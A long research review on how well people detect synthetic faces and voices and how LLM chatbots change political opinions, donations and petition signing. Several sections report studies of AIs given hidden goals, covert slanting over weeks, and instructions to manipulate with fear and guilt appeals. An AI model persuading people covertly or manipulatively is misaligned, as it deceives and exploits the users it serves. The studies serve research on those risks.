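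Accuracy fell with age, most steeply for audio and for video with sound. Younger participants were most accurate on videos with sound, the format on which older participants were least accurate. Cooke and colleagues suspect hearing loss, which is common in old age and corrected less often than poor eyesight, but they didn't test anyone's hearing. They also speculate that older people depend more on combining sight and sound, which could make a mismatch between lips and voice harder to notice.

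But age accounted for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy between participants, so many older people outperformed younger ones.

Frank and colleagues found a much larger age difference in Germany, where estimated accuracy at judging voices fell from 69% in the youngest group to 51% in the oldest. The synthetic German voices were lower quality than the others and sounded robotic and noisy. Age made little difference to how well American and Chinese participants judged more convincing voices in their own languages, because almost everyone was guessing. Frank and colleagues conclude that demographic differences matter while fakes still have noticeable flaws, but that these differences largely disappear once the flaws are gone.

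If that is right, better voice cloning will close the age gap by making young people as bad at spotting fakes as older people are. But people can do worse than guess. Washburn and colleagues' participants preferred the fake faces to the real ones, and the older participants did so more strongly. So an age gap could persist, or reopen, wherever fakes become hyperreal.

In the study of German speakers cited by Cohn and colleagues, age made no difference with text, but older participants were less likely to recognise AI-generated audio. In another study in their review, computer-generated voices sounded more human to people aged 54 to 72 than to those aged 20 to 38.

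Results for video are less consistent. Washburn and colleagues cite an overview of studies that found no consistent relationship between age and the detection of video deepfakes. But those studies were not designed to compare age groups, and some had few older participants. Another experiment found that older adults had more trouble detecting deepfakes. In Cooke and colleagues' data, accuracy declined with age on silent video, but less steeply than on clips with sound. Age therefore seems more likely to have a small effect on detecting fake video than none, and that effect may depend largely on the soundtrack.

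Older people may also be unaware of the problem. In *AI virtual digital human influencers vs. human influencers*, researchers asked older viewers about short health videos, some with human presenters and some with AI-generated ones. Many were sure they could tell the difference, and one said a single look was usually enough, but their judgements followed no consistent method. Younger people can also be overconfident about deepfakes.

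### Trusting and remembering artificial faces

People looking at a profile picture are more likely to wonder whether the stranger seems trustworthy than whether the face is real, so a synthetic face can influence them without their questioning it. In *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults*, Alberts and Castel (2025) showed 36 faces to 96 students and 96 adults aged 54 to 81. Half the faces were artificial, but the researchers did not mention this to the participants.

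On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave real faces an average trust rating of 5.0 and artificial faces 3.8. The older adults gave real faces 5.4 and artificial faces 5.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The older adults were more trusting overall, and the gap between the age groups was much wider for artificial faces.

Either the older adults didn't notice that some faces were artificial, or they noticed and didn't mind. Alberts and Castel lean towards the first explanation, because other studies have found that young and old people are similarly distrustful of faces labelled as computer-generated. Alberts and Castel did not measure eyesight, which could also play a part.

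Unlike modern deepfakes, these faces came from FaceGen, a program that converts a photograph into a computer-graphics version of the same face, and they look artificial. The students' caution probably depended on noticing this. It may not protect them against faces that look like photographs, and the age difference could shrink for the same reason it shrank with Frank and colleagues' better voices.

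The participants also learned that some of the faces belonged to scammers. Both age groups then trusted those faces less, and the older adults remembered who was a scammer about as well as the students did. Students remembered the labels of real faces better than those of artificial ones (72% against 64% correct). The older adults showed a similar gap (68% against 62%), though it was not statistically reliable, so the results don't clearly show that the two groups remember artificial faces differently.

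The memory result may reverse with newer AI-generated faces. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) found that people recognised AI-generated faces more accurately than real ones in a memory task.

### Languages and countries

Cooke and colleagues found that people were slightly worse at judging clips in languages they didn't speak (51.3% accuracy) than in familiar ones (54.5%). They conclude that people who speak only one language may be easier to deceive.

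Their data offer limited support for this. Only 75 participants reported speaking a language other than English fluently, so for nearly everyone the comparison was between English and non-English clips. The foreign-language fakes may just have been more convincing. Accuracy was also 2.5 percentage points lower for foreign languages in videos without sound. Participants might have been reading lips, but a difference between the clips would be a simpler explanation.

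A fairer test has native and non-native speakers judge the same recordings. Cooke and colleagues cite one such study, in which native English speakers were better than non-native speakers at spotting synthetic English. This suggests that people miss cues in a language they know less well, but it doesn't mean that speakers of some languages are generally easier to fool. Mai and colleagues tested synthetic voices in English and Mandarin in 2023 and found that listeners detected them about equally often in both.

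Knowing a language well can also mislead people. Ivory and colleagues cite research in which people took a regional accent as strong evidence that a speaker was real, because they assumed AI couldn't imitate such accents convincingly. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial Finnish in a Turing test made much the same mistake.

Frank and colleagues' survey gives the best comparison between countries. The table shows how often participants judged each kind of item to be human.

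| | Real items judged human | Synthetic items judged human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faces** | | | |
| United States | 74% | 78% | 49% |
| Germany | 71% | 79% | 46% |
| China | 61% | 61% | 50% |
| **Voices** | | | |
| United States | 74% | 72% | 51% |
| Germany | 77% | 59% | 59% |
| China | 58% | 55% | 52% |

Chinese participants identified more synthetic faces than Americans did, but they also mistook more real faces for synthetic ones. The two groups were therefore almost equally accurate and differed mainly in response bias.

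Even the difference in bias is uncertain. Frank and colleagues used a seven-point scale with "unsure" at the midpoint, which the table counts as not human. Chinese participants tended to give ratings closer to the midpoint, so some of their apparent suspicion may have been reluctance to commit to an answer. The Chinese sample was also younger and better educated than the others, with hardly anyone over 65.

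Voice results are even harder to compare across countries, because people in each country heard their own language, produced by a system trained on that language. Germans scored highest, but probably mainly because the synthetic German voices sounded robotic. The results did not divide by cultural thinking style, although Frank and colleagues had expected it to matter because psychologists often describe East Asians as attending more to context and Westerners more to individual objects.

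### Knowledge, trust and analytical thinking

People who say they know a lot about deepfakes are hardly any better at spotting them. In Cooke and colleagues' study, people who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for those who were unfamiliar. Self-reports are a poor measure of knowledge, and someone who has read about deepfakes may never have practised detecting them. In some experiments, training people to look for particular flaws has been more successful.

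Playing a detection game repeatedly without such training doesn't seem to help much. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell photographs from deliberately difficult images made by the generator Midjourney. They averaged 54% and improved little over repeated attempts.

Frank and colleagues found that some traits mainly shifted people's bias towards answering "real" or "synthetic" and left their overall accuracy much the same. People who trusted others more were better at recognising real items and worse at catching synthetic ones, whether faces, voices or texts. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking showed the reverse pattern. Those more familiar with deepfakes were more suspicious of images but less suspicious of voices.

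Trust in AI might matter separately from trust in people. In the study of dental photographs, participants who trusted AI-generated answers more were more likely to mistake enhanced images for real ones. The study covered only one narrow kind of image, and a correlation can't show that trusting AI causes the mistakes.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues looked for traits that explain how well people tell real items from fakes, using two unusually large samples of students. They scored each student by the probability that a randomly chosen real item would get a higher "real" rating than a randomly chosen fake, so a score of 0.5 means guessing. The 2,203 students who judged StyleGAN2 faces averaged 0.53. Each judged 200 faces, and their scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92, which is more variation than luck alone would produce. None of the seven traits tested, which included analytical thinking, mood and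 knowledge of the internet, explained the variation.

Another 1,901 students watched ten-second videos, some with swapped faces or similar manipulations, and averaged 0.67. Here students who were more analytical, less cheerful at the time or more at ease with technology did slightly better, but each of these accounted for at most about 1% of the differences between students. Knowing internet terms such as "phishing" again made no detectable difference.

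Analytical thinking was a much better predictor in the research on news headlines. This makes sense because readers can judge whether a headline is plausible, but a portrait of a stranger contains no claim to check. Video falls somewhere in between, since viewers can at least look for lips that don't match the words or a face that moves strangely.

### Exceptional face recognition and familiar people

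Super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of recognising and matching faces, tend to be better than ordinary viewers at detecting synthetic faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of synthetic faces, compared with 30% and 31% in two groups of ordinary viewers.

The fakes came from StyleGAN3, a successor to the generator Washburn and colleagues used. Super-recognisers gained as much as everyone else from a short lesson on visible flaws, such as a misplaced tooth, so before the lesson they had probably been relying on something else, perhaps a sense that the faces were too average. They still missed most of the fakes. In an earlier study of deepfake videos they had no advantage, so the skill may be limited to still images.

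In theory, knowing the person shown could help anyone spot a fake. People recognise familiar faces even in very poor photographs and notice small changes to those faces. But they also know that a friend looks different from one picture to the next, which could make them more likely to accept a slightly wrong image.

Kramer and colleagues found that viewers could not tell ChatGPT-made images of celebrities from genuine photographs. Celebrities are a limited test, since people mostly know them from posed and edited pictures. A parent might do better with a synthetic image of their own child.

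Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a voice clone and the original speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Voice-clone fraud depends on listeners hearing a voice that sounds like a particular person and wrongly concluding that the person is speaking.

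In most such experiments, the listeners have never met the speaker. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) notes that people remember the voices of partners and friends in much more detail, and so may be harder to fool with clones of them. It also suggests that musicians, phoneticians and people who often hear AI-generated speech could have an advantage. The paper's experiments used unfamiliar voices, so these are hypotheses. Even a close relative would have less to judge the voice by in a short, frightened phone call than in a clear experimental recording.

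### Whether skill with faces carries over to voices

If some people were generally gullible, those who fell for synthetic faces should also fall for synthetic voices. Ivory and colleagues tested this by having the same 172 people, all aged 18 to 30, judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of each synthetic. Participants saw each face for just under three seconds and could play each voice only once. The synthetic voices were clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial tool.

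| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 54% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Participants at or below chance | 13% | 35% |

People's scores on faces barely predicted their scores on voices. The correlation was about 0.15, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and one score accounted for 2% of the variation in the other. Ivory and colleagues conclude that detection skill may be specific to each medium. They advise courts and police not to assume that an expert on synthetic images is also an expert on synthetic audio.

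This result is weaker evidence than it seems that detecting fake faces and detecting fake voices are separate skills. With only 40 voices and accuracy so close to chance, luck alone would spread participants' d′ scores by about 0.4, and the actual spread was 0.45. Most of the differences in voice scores were therefore probably noise, which hides any real correlation with face scores. A rough correction for noise in both tests raises the correlation to about 0.4, with a very wide margin of error. Ivory and colleagues argue that even a statistically significant correlation of the size they observed would hardly matter in practice, but their argument applies to scores on a short test and not necessarily to the underlying skills.

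So a moderate general ability could still exist. But the data do rule out using a quick test on faces to decide who needs protection from cloned voices. Other findings are evidence against a single gullible type. Older people in the German-speaking study did worse with audio but not with text, and super-recognisers' advantage with still faces did not extend to video.

The tendency to answer "real" carried over from faces to voices about as weakly as skill did, although that link was statistically significant. Confidence carried over strongly, with confidence about faces accounting for 66% of the variation in confidence about voices. Participants tended to be more confident in their correct judgements of faces, but their confidence about voices was almost useless as a guide to accuracy. Someone who is justifiably confident about spotting fake faces may therefore be just as confident, with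 far less reason, about a voice on the phone.

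## Changing one's mind after talking with an AI

Being good at spotting fakes may not protect people from persuasion, since a chatbot can change their minds without passing for human. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments around real elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters chat with an LLM about the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The LLM was randomly assigned to argue for one of two leading candidates. Conversations lasted roughly six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Before and after, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (for one candidate) to 100 (for the other).

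| | Participants | Gap in preference, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gap in intended votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0–3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5–12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7–13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap is the difference between people whose chatbot backed one candidate and people whose chatbot backed the other. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap.

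The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts. When Lin and colleagues told the LLM to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar instruction made a chatbot much less persuasive when it argued against conspiracy theories.

PsyPost reports that the US chatbots were particularly good at softening the views of opposition voters. This may be partly because committed supporters start near the end of the scale and can hardly move any further towards their own candidate. But after talking with a chatbot that backed their candidate, Trump supporters rated themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote, and Harris supporters 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from people who hadn't already said they were certain to vote. The effect was less consistent in Canada and Poland.

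### Searching for the people who move most

Lin and colleagues also searched the Canadian and Polish data for traits that went with a larger effect. They used a causal forest, a method for finding groups that respond differently to the same treatment. It works roughly like this:

1. Draw a random part of the sample.
2. Try many yes-or-no questions, such as "older than 45?", and keep the one that best separates people with a large effect from people with a small one. The effect in each group is the difference in outcome between those who got one chatbot and those who got the other.
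3. Split each group again in the same way until the groups become too small. The result is one tree.
4. Grow many more trees from other random parts of the sample.
5. To estimate the effect for a certain kind of person, find the participants who most often end up in the same final group as that person, and compare the two chatbots among them.

In its simplest form, the estimate for someone with traits x is

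τ̂(x) = Ȳ₁(x) − Ȳ₀(x)

Ȳ₁(x) and Ȳ₀(x) are the average outcomes under the two chatbots, with each participant weighted by how often they share a final group with a person who has traits x.

The forest could split on 19 traits in Canada and 18 in Poland, including age, education, political views, everyday use of AI and general trust in AI. Lin and colleagues ranked the traits by how often and how early the trees split on them, then estimated the effects among participants they had held back. In Canada, trust in AI ranked first, and people who trusted AI more changed their views more. In Poland, age ranked first, and older people changed their views less. The age pattern is reversed for synthetic faces and voices, which older people tend to be worse at detecting.

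These results are only suggestive. Lin and colleagues ran the search after seeing the main results, and a forest ranks some trait first even when everyone responds alike. The forest could use trust in AI in both countries but ranked it first in only one. Counting splits also favours traits with many possible values, such as age in years, because they offer more places to split than traits with two or three.

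The samples are also small. The Canadian forest used only the 766 people whose chatbot could use facts. If Lin and colleagues had simply compared the more trusting half of them with the less trusting half, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 5 points either way, which is half the size of the whole effect. Holding back some participants makes the margin wider.

### A test planned in advance

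Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) preregistered six possible moderators for *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which means they put their predictions and planned analysis on record before collecting the data.

The study's 1,523 American participants each considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, researchers randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute conversation with an LLM instructed to argue for one side, a three-minute conversation with an LLM that just discussed the topic, or no conversation. Participants then said whether they supported or opposed the proposal.

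LLMs instructed to argue moved people's answers by 10.6 percentage points more than LLMs without such instructions. The uninstructed LLMs had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), even though Aldahoul and colleagues chose models whose usual answers leaned strongly left or right on the topic.

Five of the six moderators concerned how receptive a person might be: trust in LLMs, familiarity with them, belief that they are politically neutral, interest in politics, and the breadth of news a person follows. None of these five made a statistically significant difference after Aldahoul and colleagues corrected for multiple tests.

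This is better evidence than the forest's rankings, but it doesn't prove that people are equally persuadable. Aldahoul and colleagues assigned more conversations to uninstructed LLMs, which had no average effect that a trait could strengthen or weaken. The conversations with instructed LLMs are the real test, and their estimates are imprecise. People who saw LLMs as neutral seemed to move more, with an odds ratio of 1.26 for each standard deviation (1 would mean no difference, p = 0.07). That result is compatible with anything from no difference to an odds ratio of about 1.6. People with more interest in politics seemed to move less (odds ratio 0.76, p = 0.049 before correction).

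Aldahoul and colleagues dismiss both results as noise, partly because the signs flipped in the uninstructed conversations. The flip is weak evidence because those conversations had no average effect, but chance could still produce about two borderline results among so many tests.

The sixth moderator was whether the LLM argued against the participant's own party. Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted that this would make no difference, and their pilot study had suggested that opponents would move more. Instead, people moved about 6 points less when the LLM argued against their party than when it argued for it. This was the only moderator that remained significant after correction for testing six of them. Its p-value was 0.006, and the smallest of the six had to be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The effect met this threshold only when they pooled all the conversations, and they want to see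 it replicated before anyone treats it as established.

This result is compatible with the election experiments, in which opponents moved most, because the two teams measured different things. The election experiments used a 100-point scale, on which an opponent has plenty of room to move and a supporter has little. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded a single choice between support and oppose, so they counted participants as moved only if they switched sides. A loyal Republican might warm to a Democratic proposal without switching to support.

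### People who say they were persuaded

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety) with an LLM once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated how much it had changed their views.

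People reported changing their minds more if they trusted LLMs more, were more agreeable or extraverted, or had a higher need for cognition (a liking for effortful thinking). Trust was the strongest predictor. The result for need for cognition is surprising if one expects people who avoid effortful thinking to be easier to persuade.

However, everyone in Talk2AI talked to an LLM, so the study has no comparison group and can't measure a persuasive effect. Agreeable people might have reported just as much change after reading a leaflet. People who trust LLMs may expect to learn something from them and so say that they did. The rating also doesn't record the direction of the change, so someone whom the LLM made more certain of their original view could truthfully report a large change.

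Participants also rated how strongly they held their initial position, and these ratings mostly stayed the same. Those who began highly convinced rarely became less so, even after four conversations. Carrillo and colleagues advise interpreting the opinion-change score as how influenced participants felt, not as a direct measure of lasting change.

Some people seem to consistently report more change than others, for reasons that the measured traits mostly don't capture. In one of the study's statistical models, traits and features of the conversation explained 17% of the differences in reported change. Adding a personal baseline for each participant raised this to 55%. A general tendency to pick high numbers would produce the same pattern.

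The sample is also selective. Recruitment began with 2,545 people, and only 814 finished all four conversations. People who dislike talking to machines had more reason than others to drop out.

Carrillo and colleagues' design can't support their title's claim that LLMs persuade "only" susceptible people. That would require showing that everyone else's views stayed where they would have been without the LLM. The study does show that people who trust LLMs are more likely to say that an LLM influenced them. Together with the Canadian forest result and the preregistered null result, this leaves trust in AI as a plausible but unconfirmed moderator.

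### Whether most groups move by similar amounts

An older argument in political science implies that searches like these will mostly find nothing. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues that people who receive the same information tend to shift their opinions in the same direction and by similar, small amounts, whatever their background and even if, like Democrats and Republicans, they start with different opinions. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck reached a similar conclusion about political advertising in 2020, after 59 experiments in which the ads had small effects regardless of who watched them.

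One view is that only uninformed voters are easy to persuade. A rival view is that people become more committed to their beliefs when they meet evidence against their side, so a good argument would push some groups further from its conclusion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the largest body of relevant data. British participants discussed policy issues with either an LLM or a human persuader, without being told which. The LLM changed opinions more than the humans did. Its lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, and in those 45 it ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points on a 100-point scale.

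Of 14 traits tested, only knowledge of the issue and prior opinion clearly altered the lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people relatively opposed to the position (25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those relatively in favour (75th percentile). Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who already agreed had less room to move.

This supports the parallel view less directly than it seems to, because the study tested whether the traits predicted the LLM's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect. If one age group were easier for both LLMs and humans to persuade, the lead could still be the same at every age.

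The election data partly fit this view. In Canada, the chatbots' effect on intended votes did not differ detectably between supporters of the two candidates. Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 15 points towards approval, while strong supporters moved 6 points away from it. The difference between these shifts is borderline statistically significant, and the case for legalisation may just have been easier to argue.

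Gender may also make some difference. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describes an experiment in which an AI voice phoned about 4,300 Americans and argued with them for two or three minutes about defence spending or aid to the poor. On average, women changed their views more than men did. The researchers, from Brigham Young University and Purdue University, caution that this association doesn't show that gender is the cause. Views shifted more on defence spending than on aid to the poor, and whether the AI's voice was male or female made no detectable difference.

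The evidence supports a loose form of the parallel view fairly well. Most groups move in the direction the AI pushes, and no common trait separates people who move from people who don't. It is much less certain that groups move by equal amounts. One group could easily move a quarter or a half more than another without most of these experiments detecting it.

### Whether expertise protects

Knowing about the topic helps a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the LLM's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This reduction of about a quarter applies to the lead, not to the total effect. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, being generally interested in politics and following a broad range of news did not reliably protect people.

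Education has had less direct testing. Lin and colleagues included it in both of their forests, and it did not rank first in either. If education strongly protected people from being persuaded, some study should have shown it by now, though studies could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Skill in argument seems a more promising defence, though Hackenburg and colleagues studied it in the people doing the persuading. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary online participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers who canvass the public, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

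| Human persuader | Change in opinion, in points | LLM's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The change in opinion is measured against people who chatted with an LLM about something non-political. The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the LLM and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

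The LLM seems to be more persuasive than the debaters because it writes more. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the LLM to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

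Listeners were poor judges of those claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. A knowledgeable listener can probably rebut any one of 37 claims, but rebutting all of them in a conversation of about 14 minutes is much harder.

None of this measures how much a debater's own opinion would change. Practice at finding flaws in arguments might make debaters harder to persuade, but it might also make them quicker to appreciate a strong argument. The need-for-cognition result in Talk2AI is weak evidence for the latter.

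### Acting without a change of mind

The LLM was also better than the canvassers at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the LLM raised donations by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found no sign that whatever changes people's opinions also gets them to act. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, LLMs tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking with the LLM raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points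 in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared versions of the AI, with 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. Versions that changed opinions more did not get more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed reliably from zero.

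These correlations are very uncertain because there were so few versions to compare. By a standard calculation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 and the second from −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signatures, from 16 to 24 points, so a real relationship would be hard to see. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight at winning signatures, while a mixture of all the techniques was the most effective.

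The correlations also compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed the petition. In an exploratory analysis that comes closer to showing this, opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A check suggested that a lack of room on the opinion scale didn't explain why supporters' opinions changed less.

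The US election experiment followed the same pattern, with opponents changing their preference and supporters becoming more likely to vote. Someone who already agrees with a cause can seem immune to persuasion in an experiment that measures opinions, yet be the easiest person to persuade to act.

### Repeated and covert persuasion

Most of this evidence comes from single conversations with an AI meant to persuade. A more realistic worry is a chatbot that people use every day and that quietly favours one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used the same chatbot without the bias. A third used the unbiased chatbot and then had one openly persuasive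 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert chatbot may have been so weak because users had to bring up its subject first. People don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy, and when they do, they may want a quick answer rather than a debate. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its effect, although a brief lesson about AI did offer some protection in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

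If so, the figure of 0.034 combines how often people met the argument with how strongly they responded to it. It is good evidence of how a slanted chatbot would affect its users over two months, at least on one policy, but much weaker evidence of how susceptible they are.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world. AI can also start the conversation, as it did in the phone experiment. But the participants had signed up for a study and knew that an AI would call, and people who get such a call unexpectedly can hang up.

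The effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the initial shift remained after a month. After five to ten months, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with LLMs and expert humans. The LLM's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A persuader who wants a lasting change would probably need people who are willing to keep talking. In everyday life, differences in susceptibility may depend more on that willingness than on how people respond to any one argument.

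Finding out who is most open to slow, covert influence would take a very large experiment. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 27,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting a difference between old and young that is half that size would take about 430,000 people, using Gelman's factor of 16. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would lower both numbers, but they would still far exceed the size of existing studies.

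## Differences between countries and languages in AI persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion have recruited people in a few rich countries. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders, and most of their 17,422 participants came from English-speaking countries. Comparing countries is also difficult when the subject differs between them. The election chatbots had about three times as much effect in Canada and Poland as in the United States, but they argued about different candidates.

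Google DeepMind's manipulation study, published in March 2026, is the main attempt to run similar experiments in rich countries and a poorer one. Akbulut and colleagues tested the LLM Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, of whom 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

### How the DeepMind study worked

Each participant dealt with one of three domains. In public policy, they considered a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

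Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. Some turned over cards with arguments for one side. Others had at least five exchanges with an AI that had a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive. The rest talked with an AI that had the same kind of goal but was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Because the cards were one-sided too, the study measures how much more the AI persuades people than one-sided written arguments do, which is less than its full persuasive effect.

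Afterwards, participants marked their view again. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the promoted side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone on the opposing side crossed the midpoint. Participants could then sign a petition or ask to consult a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra bonus on their investment plan, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

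The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, in the order cards / AI with a goal only / AI told to manipulate.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Flipped belief | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
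| Committed money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

The AI added most in finance and least in health, where it had no detectable effect on either kind of commitment. The health cards, which were reviews from other users, may have been hard to beat because they changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health.

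Telling the AI to manipulate people in the policy conversations raised the share of replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but produced no detectable gain in any outcome. People changed less when the AI appealed to fear and guilt, though it may have used these appeals because people resisted.

### What the comparison with India measures

Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US on four outcomes in three domains and found statistically significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions were flipped beliefs in policy and in finance, where India did not differ detectably from the UK. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's appendix (the main text says 9 of 14). In health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment but less likely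 to strengthen their beliefs.

It would be easy to conclude that AI manipulates Indians into acting more readily. But these tests combine all three conditions, including the third of participants who saw only cards. They compare how often people in each country changed their minds or paid, whatever had persuaded them. A difference in susceptibility to the AI would be

(India with AI − India with cards) − (UK with AI − UK with cards)

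The paper reports outcomes for each condition with the countries combined, and tests for differences between countries with the conditions combined. It doesn't report outcomes for each condition within each country, so this difference can't be calculated.

The published figures do narrow down the possibilities. The standard test for a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

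where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes and p is the share in both samples together. The paper's p-values give z, and its tables give the sample sizes and the total number of commitments. Solving for the shares gives these approximate figures:

| | UK | US | India | Added by AI, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed petition | 34% | 34% | 46% | 6.0 points |
| Donated to campaign group | 9% | 13% | 20% | 2.6 points |
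| Asked for health adviser | 15% | 16% | 36% | 0.9 points |
| Paid for supplement trial | 4% | 8% | 23% | 0.8 points |

In the supplement trial, the payment rate was about 19 points higher in India than in the UK, but the AI added less than one point overall, so most of that gap must have had another cause. Indian participants almost certainly paid more often in the card condition too. If Indians who saw only cards had paid at the British rate of 4%, about 12% of the Britons and Americans who saw cards would have had to pay to reach that condition's total number of payments, compared with about 3% of those who talked with the AI. The AI would then have cut payments in the UK and US by about three quarters, which is hard to believe.

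Petitions are a different matter, because the AI's average effect was larger. At least three very different stories fit the published totals:

| Share signing the petition | India, cards | India, AI | UK and US, cards | UK and US, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds the same everywhere | 42% | 48% | 30% | 36% |
| AI works only in India | 32% | 53% | 34% | 34% |
| AI works only in the UK and US | 46% | 46% | 29% | 37% |

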